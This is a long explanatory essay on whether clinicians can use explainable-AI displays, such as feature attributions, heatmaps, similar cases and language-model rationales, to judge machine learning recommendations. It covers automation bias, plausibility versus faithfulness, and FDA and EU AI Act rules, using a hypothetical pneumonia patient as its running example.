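# Can clinicians use explanations to judge machine learning recommendations?

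## What an explanation is and what it means to judge a system by it

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a treatment recommendation for a particular patient. Older systems apply rules that people wrote, such as one that triggers a warning when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. A doctor who doubts the warning can look up the rule. With machine learning, a developer instead gives an algorithm thousands of past records or images together with their outcomes, and the algorithm adjusts the settings of a model until its predictions closely match those outcomes. A large model may have millions of settings, and nobody can find a medical reason for a recommendation by reading them. Many developers therefore add an explanation, which is information displayed beside the recommendation about why the model made it.

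Explanations are meant to help clinicians tell good machine learning recommendations from bad ones by showing the reasons behind them. Doctors judge a colleague's opinion in much the same way, by asking what it is based on. Whether this works for software is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as an explanation and what counts as success.

Some researchers define "explanation" strictly. Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centered XAI* (XAI is short for explainable artificial intelligence), adopt a definition that requires an explanation to approximate the system's model accurately and to be comprehensible to a human. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, set the same two conditions and call them completeness and interpretability. Under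 these definitions, anything misleading does not count as an explanation. However, a clinician at the bedside can see whether a display is comprehensible but cannot check whether it approximates the model accurately. The looser sense is therefore more useful, because it allows an explanation to be inaccurate.

### One patient, four explanations

In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old man comes to an emergency department with pneumonia. The software estimates a 25% risk that he will need intensive care within 48 hours and recommends a monitored bed instead of an ordinary ward. The hospital can choose among four products that all give this estimate and recommendation, and differ only in the data they use and the reason they display.

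A product that works from the patient's record might display a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the prediction:

| Item | Contribution to predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline (average patient) | 12% |
| Age | +6 points |
| Lactate | +9 points |
| Blood pressure | −2 points |
| Prediction for this patient | 25% |

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen or for other reasons. The best-known method for calculating the shares, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a joint payoff among players. The software runs the model many times. It first hides the patient's three values from the model, usually by substituting other patients' values and averaging the predictions, which gives the baseline of 12%. It then reveals the values one at a time and records how far the prediction moves at each step.

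The size of a step depends on what the model already has. Suppose that revealing lactate first moves the prediction from 12% to 20%, a step of 8 points. If the model already has the age, lactate moves it from 17% to 27%, a step of 10. If it has only the blood pressure, the move is from 10% to 18%, and if it has both, from 15% to 25%. Three inputs allow six orders of revealing, and across those six orders the steps for lactate are 8, 8, 8, 10, 10 and 10. Their average is the 9 in the table. In general, for a model with n inputs,

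share of input i = (1 / n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [prediction with i and everything revealed before it − prediction with only what came before it].

Ten inputs already allow more than 3.6 million orders, so practical software approximates the sum.

The shares in such a table always add up to the prediction because the method constructs them to, so they add up just as exactly for a badly mistaken model as for a good one. The 9 points for lactate describe the model's output and do not mean that lowering the man's lactate would lower his risk by 9 points.

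A product that reads the chest radiograph would more naturally display a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image regions that most affected the output. One way to make it is to cover each small patch of the image in turn, run the model again and note how far the predicted risk falls. If covering a patch over the lower right lung takes the prediction from 25% to 16%, the software colours that patch red. A patch near the shoulder stays clear if covering it changes nothing. Other methods produce a similar picture by calculating how much a small change in each pixel would affect the output. With either approach, the clinician can see which regions the output is sensitive to but must guess what in a region mattered, whether it was the density of the lung, the edge of the heart, or a tube that lies across both.

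An example-based explanation shows the clinician earlier patients whom the model treats as similar to the new one. The model represents each patient as a long list of numbers, and patients it treats alike have lists that are close together. The software calculates the distance from the new patient's list to that of every patient in an archive and displays the nearest few with their outcomes, perhaps five earlier patients with pneumonia, two of whom went to intensive care. The clinician can then compare them with the new patient. But this similarity is calculated from the model's representation, and two patients may be close together because their illnesses are similarly severe or because the same machine took both radiographs.

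The last product uses a language model and displays a written rationale, for instance that a raised lactate in an older patient with pneumonia suggests poor oxygen delivery and that close monitoring is therefore prudent. A language model produces text piece by piece, with each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. In a chain-of-thought explanation, the model writes the steps before the recommendation, so they can influence it. In other designs, the model gives the recommendation first and the rationale afterwards. Neither order guarantees that the text describes the computation that produced the recommendation. A rationale can therefore have high plausibility (how convincing it seems) but low faithfulness (how accurately it describes what the model computed), as can the other three kinds of explanation.

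Clinicians want more information than any one of these displays provides. For a study of decision support in child health, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues listed 20 pieces of information that an explanation of a diagnosis could include, and asked experienced paediatricians to rate their importance. The list includes evidence for and against the diagnosis, other possible diagnoses, the value at which a finding would have changed the diagnosis, similar cases, and the certainty of the diagnosis. Feature attribution covers the evidence for and against, and case retrieval covers the similar cases. Only one item on the list, the system's performance on other, similar cases, is about the system's track record.

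### Two judgments

Clinicians can use explanations to make two different judgments, and much of the evidence depends on the distinction between them. One is whether a recommendation is right for a particular patient. The other, which a hospital's purchasing committee may also make, is whether the system should be used at all. The two judgments can differ, since a good system gives some wrong advice and a poor one gives a lot of right advice.

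Suppose that the pneumonia patient also has asthma and that the ambulance crew gave him repeated doses of salbutamol, an inhaled drug that can itself raise lactate. If the attribution table ranks lactate highest, a doctor who knows about the salbutamol can conclude that the 25% is probably too high for this man. She has found a fault in one recommendation because she knew something the model did not have, but she has learned almost nothing that counts against the system as a whole. Now suppose instead that the heatmap highlights a corner of the radiograph where the hospital prints a label for portable machines. Staff use portable machines for patients too ill to walk to the X-ray room, so the label may well predict intensive care, but it has no medical bearing on the state of the lungs. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. The advice to give the man a monitored bed may still be right,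 but the doctor now has a reason to doubt the system's recommendations for every patient.

The two judgments also need different evidence. To judge a single recommendation, the clinician can question and re-examine the patient. An explanation of one recommendation covers only one case, so whoever decides whether to use the system needs many cases, the error rate among them, and some knowledge of where the training data came from. Paterakis and colleagues describe engineers who hand over a model with a ranked list of influential variables and believe that they have given a transparent rationale. The people who must decide want to know how the prediction would change under a feasible intervention and whether the data sources remain reliable in all conditions. Paterakis and colleagues observe that most explanation methods address the model's output and leave out the data and the quality checks.

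### Trust, accuracy and appropriate reliance

Researchers measure the effect of explanations in several ways, and the results do not always agree because the measures capture different things. Trust is the user's confidence in the system, and researchers mostly measure it by questionnaire. Accuracy is the share of decisions that the clinician gets right with the system's help. Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The most common failure is over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice. Over-reliance is usually called automation bias when it results from deference to the machine.

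When advice takes the form of a number, many experiments record how far it moves people. The participant gives a first estimate, sees the advice and gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance that the participant travelled:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a doctor first estimates a risk at 40%, sees advice of 80% and settles on 60%, her weight of advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. A value of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means that she adopted it. If the advice equals her first estimate, the fraction is undefined and researchers have to drop the case. The measure shows how much the advice influenced her, but not whether it should have. If the true risk was 80%, she moved too little, and if it was 40%, she should not have moved. An explanation that raises the average weight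 of advice has therefore made the system more persuasive, but whether that is good depends on the quality of the advice.

Accuracy takes account of the truth, but it can also mislead, because it can rise when a clinician gets no better at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose that an AI system gives right advice in 80 of 100 cases, and that a clinician accepts 70% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong. Assume for simplicity that rejecting right advice always produces an error and that rejecting wrong advice always produces the correct answer. She decides 66 cases correctly, 56 by accepting right advice and 10 by rejecting wrong advice. If an explanation then makes all the advice more convincing and raises both acceptance rates by 10 points, she decides 72 correctly, 64 by accepting and 8 by rejecting. Her accuracy has risen by 6 points, but the gap between her two acceptance rates,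 the simplest measure of discrimination, is still 20 points, and she accepts more wrong advice than before.

| Clinician's response | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Correct of 100, AI right in 80 | Correct of 100, AI right in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 50% | 66 | 58 |
| Explanation that raises both rates | 80% | 60% | 72 | 56 |
| Explanation that improves discrimination | 80% | 40% | 76 | 68 |
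| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 80 | 40 |

With a system that is right in only 40 of 100 cases, the same persuasive explanation lowers the total from 58 to 56. If the system is right with probability p, and an explanation raises both acceptance rates by d, the share of correct decisions changes by d × (2p − 1). This change is positive whenever the system is right more than half the time, regardless of how well the clinician can tell right advice from wrong. The bottom row is a cruder example of the same effect, since a clinician who accepts everything from the better system without reading it outscores all the others.

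The simplifying assumption overstates clinicians' accuracy, since a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. Relaxing it changes the totals but not the conclusion. An experiment can show that explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong only if it includes enough wrong advice and reports the responses to right and wrong advice separately. Some researchers therefore include wrong advice deliberately, as Jabbour and colleagues did in a trial of models designed to be biased.

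### Why the question has legal weight

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision support software as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excludes some of this software from the legal definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from three weeks earlier, interprets those criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must use the kind of medical information that clinicians exchange about a patient. It must support a health professional's decision without directing it. Under Criterion 4, it must enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so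 that she does not rely primarily on them. Software that fails any criterion is still lawful, but it is a device and may have to meet FDA requirements, which can include clearance or approval before sale.

The guidance is not legally binding, and developers may meet the statute in another way, but its recommendations for Criterion 4 show what the FDA thinks a review requires. They cover both judgments described above. The FDA recommends that the professional have a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, which patients the data came from, and how the algorithm performed in clinical studies, so that she can judge the system. She should also see the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected input values, so that she can judge the single recommendation. The FDA adds that a clear view of how the logic applied to the patient will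 help.

One of the FDA's examples fails on both counts. The hypothetical software reads a woman's medical record, including the report of her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The FDA classes it as a device because the professional cannot tell which inputs it considers, cannot find out whether the development and validation data were independent or how the cases were distributed, and has no information about the key variables behind the recommendation. A feature attribution would partly address the missing information about key variables, but not the missing information about the data.

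The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet Criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice independently and because automation bias grows under time pressure. A program that estimates long-term cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can escape the agency's oversight, but the same program predicting an event in the next 24 hours cannot. Sepsis alarms are devices for the same reason. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, point out in the webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency used to count urgency under Criterion 3 as well, but now considers it only under Criterion 4, as a question of whether the professional can review the advice. The invented pneumonia product, with its 48-hour horizon, would very probably be a device however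 good its explanations were, and the version that reads radiographs would be one in any case.

Criterion 4 rests on the assumption that a professional who can review the basis of a recommendation will rely on her own judgment. The FDA's recommendations to developers concern what she can see and understand. The agency writes that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases, but it does not recommend that they measure how often users reject wrong advice.

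The European Union's AI Act instead imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, but most of those duties have not begun. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. SAIG's *Tijdlijn EU AI-verordening deadlines*, a Dutch timeline from before the amendment was adopted, gives 2 August 2027 as the earlier date for Annex I products and includes medical devices among them. Under that classification, most diagnostic software has until August 2028 to comply.

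Two of the postponed provisions bear on explanation. Article 13, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use it, such as hospitals) to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Article 14, as reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limitations and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. Neither passage prescribes a particular form of explanation, such as a feature attribution or a heatmap.

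Patients have a separate right under Article 86. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person whom a decision significantly and adversely affects may obtain from the deployer an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers only systems in Annex III, so it excludes a diagnostic tool that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. Its starting date, originally 2 August 2026, is less clear than the others. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* describes a postponement of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which does not include Article 86 because that article is in Chapter IX. But the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, and without them the right covers few if any systems.

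Unlike the American guidance, the Act writes automation bias into law, but it requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias, which need not enable them to resist it. A tired registrar with a full waiting room may know all about automation bias and still accept the 25%. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce.

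## What makes an explanation fit expert knowledge, and why fit need not mean correctness

A doctor who wants to resist automation bias cannot order another test or call a colleague about every recommendation, so she mostly compares the software's explanation with what she already knows. Congruence is agreement between an explanation and what the explainee (the person who receives it) already believes about the disease, the patient or sound reasoning. The doctor would probably say that the explanation makes sense. That can mean at least seven things, and an explanation can meet some of them but not others.

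### The parts of congruence

The invented examples in this table concern the 74-year-old man with pneumonia.

| Part | Congruent | Incongruent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Lactate and age head the list | The weekday of admission heads the list |
| Direction | Higher lactate raises the risk | Higher lactate lowers the risk |
| Size | Lactate adds 9 points, age 6 | A slightly low sodium adds 14 points, age 1 |
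| Terms | Dense lung in the right lower lobe | An unlabelled patch of pixels |
| Causal link | Severe infection raises both the lactate and the risk | Staff measured his vital signs unusually often |
| Form | Findings for and against pneumonia, heart failure and a clot in the lung | A list of percentages |
| Conclusion | The doctor would also have chosen a monitored bed | She would have chosen an ordinary ward |

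It can be hard to settle whether a model uses the inputs an expert would use. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR* (Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined this question with electronic medical records from two hospitals in Queensland. One task was to predict whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days. Senior health administrators had suggested five predictors: previous inpatient stays, previous emergency visits, age, an index of socioeconomic status, and a stay longer than a day. Only one of these was among the top five inputs of a logistic regression, the kind of model that clinicians accept most readily. Two attribution methods for more complex models, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, each put at least three of them in the top five. But all three lists ranked the number of previous inpatient stays first.

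Brankovic and colleagues point out that many clinical inputs depend on one another, so different models can pick different inputs from the same related group. Part of the disagreement therefore has nothing to do with who is right. A clinician who judges advice by counting the familiar inputs in its explanation is also judging the choice of model and explanation method.

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer outcomes, precisely defines the direction of an input. With everything else fixed, the output should either never fall or never rise as the input rises. Developers can impose this as a monotonicity constraint in training. The definition suits lactate but not potassium or body temperature, where both extremes are dangerous and the expected direction changes partway along the scale.

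Experts have much less knowledge to draw on when they judge the size of a feature's contribution. A doctor may be sure that lactate matters more than age without having any number in mind. The 9 points for lactate in the man's attribution table also depend on the average patient he is compared with and on the model's other inputs. She can notice an absurd share, but she would have little reason to object if lactate added 7 points or 11.

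Explanations often lack causal fit even when they fit expert knowledge in other ways. In Brankovic and colleagues' second task, predicting deterioration on adult wards within eight hours, both SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition ranked the number of recorded vital signs among the top five inputs. Nurses take measurements more often when they are worried about a patient, so experienced staff would recognise the count as a sensible predictor. But measuring does not cause deterioration, so the count does not help a doctor find something to treat. Sometimes a non-causal link even runs in the opposite direction to the one experts expect. For example, one model associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more intensively.

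The form of an explanation matters because doctors usually reason with a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could account for the findings. They want to know, for example, which findings favour pneumonia over heart failure. A raised lactate occurs in severe cases of both, so its 9 points do not help distinguish them, however accurate the points are. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) lists misalignment with clinical reasoning among the persistent barriers to adopting these systems.

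Agreement with the conclusion differs from the other kinds of fit because it concerns the recommendation, not the reasons for it. Either can occur without the other. If the heatmap highlights the label for portable X-ray machines and the software recommends a monitored bed, the doctor may agree with the recommendation but reject the reason. If the attribution table ranks lactate first for a man whose lactate is high because of salbutamol, the inputs, direction, size and terms all look right, but the risk estimate is still too high.

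### How people compare an explanation with their own

The philosopher Paul Thagard set out a theory of explanatory coherence in 1989. Two statements cohere when one explains the other, or when together they explain something else, and they conflict when they contradict each other. Observations have some credibility of their own, and people accept the set of statements that coheres best. On this theory, the doctor accepts "raised lactate, therefore high risk" because it connects with the man's fever, his fast breathing and what she has learned about sepsis. She can make these connections even if the software used none of them.

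The psychologist Tania Lombrozo found in experiments published in 2007 that people also favour explanations with fewer causes. Her participants diagnosed imaginary aliens whose symptoms could come from one disease or two, and they needed disproportionately strong evidence before they preferred the two-disease explanation. The same preference could lead a doctor treating the pneumonia patient to conclude that the infection alone raised his lactate, when the salbutamol raised it too.

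The computer scientist Tim Miller brought much of this research into the study of AI with a 2019 review. He emphasised that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and that they select a few causes from many. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which proposes a rubric for written explanations, adopts Miller's criterion that a good explanation cites facts the explainee judges to be true or likely to be true. The explainee makes this judgment using the same beliefs that the explanation may need to correct. *Sensible AI* (2022) makes a harsher argument. It draws on the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who held that people making sense of events want a good story more than an accurate one, and gives the hypothetical example of a radiologist who does not look closely at a heatmap from a model that relies on spurious correlations.

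These theories describe tendencies. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned the idea of comparison into a formula and tested its predictions. They proposed that people expect an AI system to decide as they would, and that they read its explanation by comparing it with the one they would have given themselves. If c is a label that the AI might have assigned to a picture, e is the heatmap and the sum covers both possible labels, then

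P(c given e) = P(c) × L(e, c) / sum of P(c′) × L(e, c′).

P(c) is how likely the person thought the label before seeing the heatmap. L(e, c) is how probable this heatmap would be if the person were explaining label c, and it shrinks exponentially as the heatmap differs more from the person's own:

L(e, c) = λ × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity)).

For one picture in the experiment, the two options were "toaster" and "quill". Suppose a participant begins 70% confident that the AI answered "toaster". She then sees a heatmap with a similarity of 0.3 to the region she would have marked for a toaster and 0.8 to the one for a quill. With λ set to 4 for illustration, this heatmap is exp(4 × 0.5), or about 7.4, times as probable if the AI answered "quill" as if it answered "toaster". Her confidence in "quill" rises from 30% to about 76%.

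The researchers used 89 everyday photographs, 30 that the AI had classified correctly and 59 that it had classified wrongly. Separate groups of participants drew the regions they considered important for each label. Another 41 people guessed the AI's answers without explanations, and 46 guessed with heatmaps. Without explanations, participants expected the correct label in 73% of trials, which supports the idea that they projected their own answers onto the AI. With heatmaps, their guesses matched the AI's answers about 14 percentage points more often when the AI was wrong, and slightly less often when it was right. The heatmap made guesses worse on 33 of the 89 photographs. Across the photographs, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.86 with participants' guesses.

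This is good evidence about how people read heatmaps, and it is somewhat encouraging that a strange explanation alerted participants to errors. But the participants could see for themselves whether the object was a toaster, and only had to work out the machine's answer. A clinician can see the software's answer but does not know whether it is correct. When a heatmap over the right lower lung resembles the one she would have drawn for pneumonia, she learns that the software may have relied on the area she would have examined, but not whether the man has pneumonia.

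### What congruence is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a congruent explanation should change the doctor's mind. Let p be the probability that the AI is right before she reads the explanation, r the share of right outputs that come with congruent explanations, and w the share of wrong outputs that do. Then

P(right given a congruent explanation) = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × w).

For an incongruent explanation, 1 − r and 1 − w replace r and w. Suppose p is 0.80 and congruent explanations accompany 90% of right outputs and 70% of wrong ones. Of 100 outputs, 86 have congruent explanations and 72 of those are right, so a congruent explanation raises her probability only to 72/86, or 0.84. The other 14 have incongruent explanations and 8 of those are right, so an incongruent explanation lowers it to 8/14, or 0.57. If congruent explanations accompany only 30% of wrong outputs, a congruent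 explanation raises her probability to 0.92 and an incongruent one lowers it to 0.36.

The last column of the next table gives her accuracy if she accepts the advice whenever the explanation is congruent and otherwise follows her own reading. The calculation assumes that her reading is correct in 70% of cases, whether or not the AI is right.

| Wrong outputs with a congruent explanation | Probability AI is right if congruent | Probability AI is right if incongruent | Her accuracy |
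|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 79% |
| 70% | 0.84 | 0.57 | 82% |
| 30% | 0.92 | 0.36 | 87% |

If she accepted every recommendation, she would be right 80% of the time. In the top row, congruent explanations are as common among wrong outputs as among right ones, so she would do better to ignore them. Her results improve in the lower rows only because some wrong outputs come with incongruent explanations. In practice, the gains would probably be smaller, since a case the software gets wrong may well be hard for her too.

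*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin et al., 2023) proves a general version of the result in the top row. It assumes that plausibility governs whether a person accepts the AI's advice. If plausibility is independent of whether the AI is right, the person accepts advice without regard to its correctness. The joint accuracy of the person and the AI is then a weighted average of their separate accuracies (here 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70% = 79%), so it cannot exceed the higher of the two. A second theorem gives the conditions for doing better, which require people to accept right outputs sufficiently more often than wrong ones.

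Measurements of whether real explanations meet those conditions have so far been discouraging. Jin and colleagues report that in their earlier work on two medical imaging tasks, the plausibility of explanations did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect predictions. In another of their studies, which tested 16 explanation methods on grading brain tumours from MRI scans, plausibility had correlations of around 0.3 to 0.4 with the quality of the model's decision. Plausibility may therefore carry some signal, at least for some tasks. But a doctor would need to know how strong that signal is for the product she uses, and she cannot estimate r and w from one patient, or even from many patients if she never learns their outcomes.

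The formula also implies that explanations should not change her average confidence. In the middle row, she sees congruent explanations in 86 of 100 cases and incongruent ones in 14, so her average confidence is 0.86 × 0.84 + 0.14 × 0.57, or about 0.80, the same as before she saw any explanations. If 0.80 was accurate, explanations should make her more confident in some cases and less confident in others. If a display raises clinicians' trust in nearly every case, either they trusted the recommendations too little before or they are giving congruence too much weight.

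Confirmation bias is a common cause of such overweighting. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a readiness to believe explanations that confirm one's own beliefs. Bayes' rule requires prior beliefs, so using them is not itself a bias. The error is treating congruence as stronger evidence than it is, for instance by updating as if the bottom row applied when the middle row does.

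A doctor can also count the same belief twice. Suppose she already thinks the man needs a monitored bed. The software's agreement with her gives her some reason to trust it more. If she then finds the explanation convincing mainly because she likes its conclusion, and raises her confidence again, both increases rest on the same opinion. The bias can affect her search for evidence too. She is more likely to look through the ambulance notes and find the salbutamol if she hoped to send the man to an ordinary ward.

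### Plausibility and faithfulness

A congruent explanation may also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't accurately describe what the model did. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg warn against conflating plausibility with faithfulness. They give the example of a system in which a separate component learns to write explanations from examples written by people. Training rewards that component for resembling human reasons, and nothing in the process makes its text reflect the computation behind the answer.

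Language models raise a similar problem on a larger scale. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines a plausible explanation as one coherent with human reasoning, and observes that current models produce such explanations readily. A model that has learned from medical text can write a rationale with familiar inputs, clinical terms, a causal story and a tidy differential diagnosis. If the doctor also likes the conclusion, all seven parts of congruence may be present, but they show her only that the model can write like a doctor. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may deceive users into believing that the model follows a rationale it does not.

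Faithfulness does not guarantee correctness either. In the salbutamol case, the attribution table may be both plausible and faithful even though the risk estimate is too high. The heatmap over the portable-machine label is faithful but implausible, yet the advice to monitor him may be right. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) treats faithfulness to the model, factual truth and validity within the domain as separate criteria, and notes that an explanation can be meaningful to a user without meeting any of them.

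Researchers nevertheless often grade explanation methods by plausibility. They typically compare the region a heatmap highlights with the region an expert marked by hand, and divide the overlap by the combined area. Jin and colleagues cite a systematic review of 312 papers that proposed new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, the most common of twelve criteria. They also cite a study of 25 machine learning practitioners in which 32% chose an explanation method based on plausibility.

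Jin and colleagues object that such a test compares the explanation with the wrong thing. They liken an explanation method to a telescope, which should reveal what is there, so the method should reveal the model's decision process rather than the expert's. If a developer keeps the model fixed and selects whichever method produces the most expert-like heatmaps, the model makes exactly as many errors as before, but more of those errors come with convincing heatmaps. Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation for a wrong output a misleading explanation, and on their analysis this selection increases the number of them. In the table above, it moves the doctor towards the top row.

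Their argument is weaker when the developer changes the model itself. They acknowledge that training a model to attend to the features experts use may improve its predictions, and its explanations would then become more plausible as a by-product. They also accept plausibility as an intermediate measure, provided researchers check whether it correlates with something useful, such as whether the output is correct.

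Jacovi and Goldberg add a moral objection in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). The person reading an explanation wants to understand the decision process, not to be persuaded that the decision is correct, even when it is. A developer who optimises for plausibility is pursuing a different goal, which Jacovi and Goldberg regard as an ethical issue. This difference also matters in practice in a hospital, because a vendor gains when clinicians accept its system's advice.

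### Whether an explanation can justify a single decision

Some critics conclude that clinicians should not use explanations for individual patients. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to deliver the trust, transparency and protection against bias that supporters expect in decisions about individual patients. Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument as saying that explanations can be useful in aggregate, but users often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible and must rely on unwarranted intuition.

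Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mostly to images. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a doctor who sees a highlighted kidney cannot tell whether the model recognised a kidney. But inputs from a health record, such as glucose and body mass index, have clear meanings. If an explanation picks these out, the doctor can consider whether they are good reasons for this prediction and weigh them against other results, as she already does when a scan suggests infection and the blood tests do not.

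The salbutamol case shows that the reply is sound, within limits. The explanation agreed with textbook medicine, since a high lactate is a textbook sign of severe illness, but that agreement did not help the doctor. She needed a faithful report that she could check against the patient. An explanation can serve this purpose only when the clinician has relevant information that the model lacks and thinks to look for it. Cinà and colleagues do not show how often both conditions are met.

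Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, question whether explanations are faithful to the model. They distinguish interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow, from explainable ones, where a second algorithm approximates the outputs of a model too complicated to follow. The approximation cannot be perfect, because a perfect one would make the complicated model unnecessary. The user therefore gets reasons that may not be the actual ones, and feels that she understands the model better when she does not, which they call "ersatz understanding". They add that the approximation may be unstable, so that changing a few pixels produces a different and possibly competing explanation. Users also tend to work explanations into stories that fit their prior beliefs.

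This criticism applies more to some methods than to others. A rationale that a language model writes after its answer may have no connection with the answer. SHAP at least summarises real changes in the model's predictions as inputs become available, although it compresses them into one number per input. Cinà and colleagues concede that explanations can be wrong and that users misread them. They answer that every technology can fail, that researchers still use significance tests even though people misuse p-values, and that hospitals can train the users of medical devices. The comparison with p-values is not entirely reassuring, because a statistician can recalculate a suspect p-value, whereas a doctor at the bedside cannot recalculate an attribution. Training could teach doctors to be cautious about explanations in general, but it would be hard to teach them to recognise a misleading one,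 since by definition it looks good.

Another criticism draws on the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Other treatments had convincing explanations but harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they reasoned that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took high doses of beta-carotene with a form of vitamin A, which were expected to protect them. They had more lung cancer and more deaths than the control group. On this view, a treatment or diagnostic program is justified by a careful test of whether it works, and a hospital that turns down a more accurate program because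 it lacks an explanation is putting patients at risk.

Babic and colleagues take a similar position and ask regulators to rely more on clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices. They compare medical AI to approved drugs, which many physicians prescribe knowing little about the trials because they trust the experts who scrutinised the evidence. They make an exception for decisions that involve fairness. If software helped decide which patients with kidney damage got scarce dialysis machines, they would prefer an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because patients may be owed a transparent procedure.

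Cinà and colleagues think this is a false choice, since a hospital can demand both a thorough evaluation and an explanation. They point out that trials are slow and expensive and often enrol unrepresentative patients, and that an explanation may expose an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. They also reject the comparison with drugs, noting that only specialists may operate a radiography machine because its operators need to know how it can fail.

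Critics and defenders of explanations are partly answering different questions, namely how often a program is right and whether it is right about a particular patient. A trial can show that a program is right in 80% of cases, which is the best reason to buy it and gives the doctor a starting probability of 0.80, but she can't learn from the trial whether her patient is among the other 20%. She might learn this from an explanation if the program's errors tend to come with odd reasons or with reasons she can check. Defenders have shown that this is possible, especially with data from health records, though critics have shown that it can't be assumed.

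Babic and colleagues suggest instead letting users rerun the model with different inputs, which avoids some of the difficulty. The doctor could enter a normal lactate for the man with pneumonia and see how far the 25% falls. She would then observe the model's behaviour directly rather than through an approximation, though she would still have to think of what to test.

### When the new finding is true

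Relying on congruence can also lead an expert to reject good advice. In the early 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall proposed that a bacterium, now known as *Helicobacter pylori*, causes stomach inflammation and ulcers. Most specialists blamed acid and stress, and many believed that bacteria could not live in the stomach. Thagard's theory of coherence explains their resistance well, because the new claim contradicted a set of beliefs that supported one another. A program that recommended antibiotics for an ulcer in 1983 would have met almost none of the criteria for congruence. Doctors changed their practice in the 1990s, after trials had shown that antibiotics kept ulcers from coming back.

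A clinician who rejects outputs with incongruent explanations will lose some advice of this kind. Even in the most favourable row of the table, where only 30% of wrong outputs have congruent explanations, 22 of every 100 outputs have incongruent explanations, and 8 of those 22 are right. Cinà and colleagues mention a doctor who distrusts a prediction because the explanation treats a laboratory result as harmless when she finds it worrying. They present this as a benefit, and it often would be, but sometimes the result is harmless.

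Jin and colleagues exclude implausible explanations of correct outputs from their definition of misleading explanations, because such cases can reveal either new knowledge or a bias in the model. The person reading the explanation may be unable to tell which. A shortcut such as the portable-machine label and a real but undiscovered sign of disease both appear as an unfamiliar feature with a large effect on the prediction. Researchers can try to tell them apart by covering the feature or by running the model at a hospital that doesn't print the label. The model should do worse there if the feature is a shortcut, whereas a real sign of disease should stay predictive. Both tests need records from many patients with known outcomes, so they have to be done by the people who validate the system, not by the doctor who has to choose a bed.

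## Experiments that make models or explanations fit clinical knowledge

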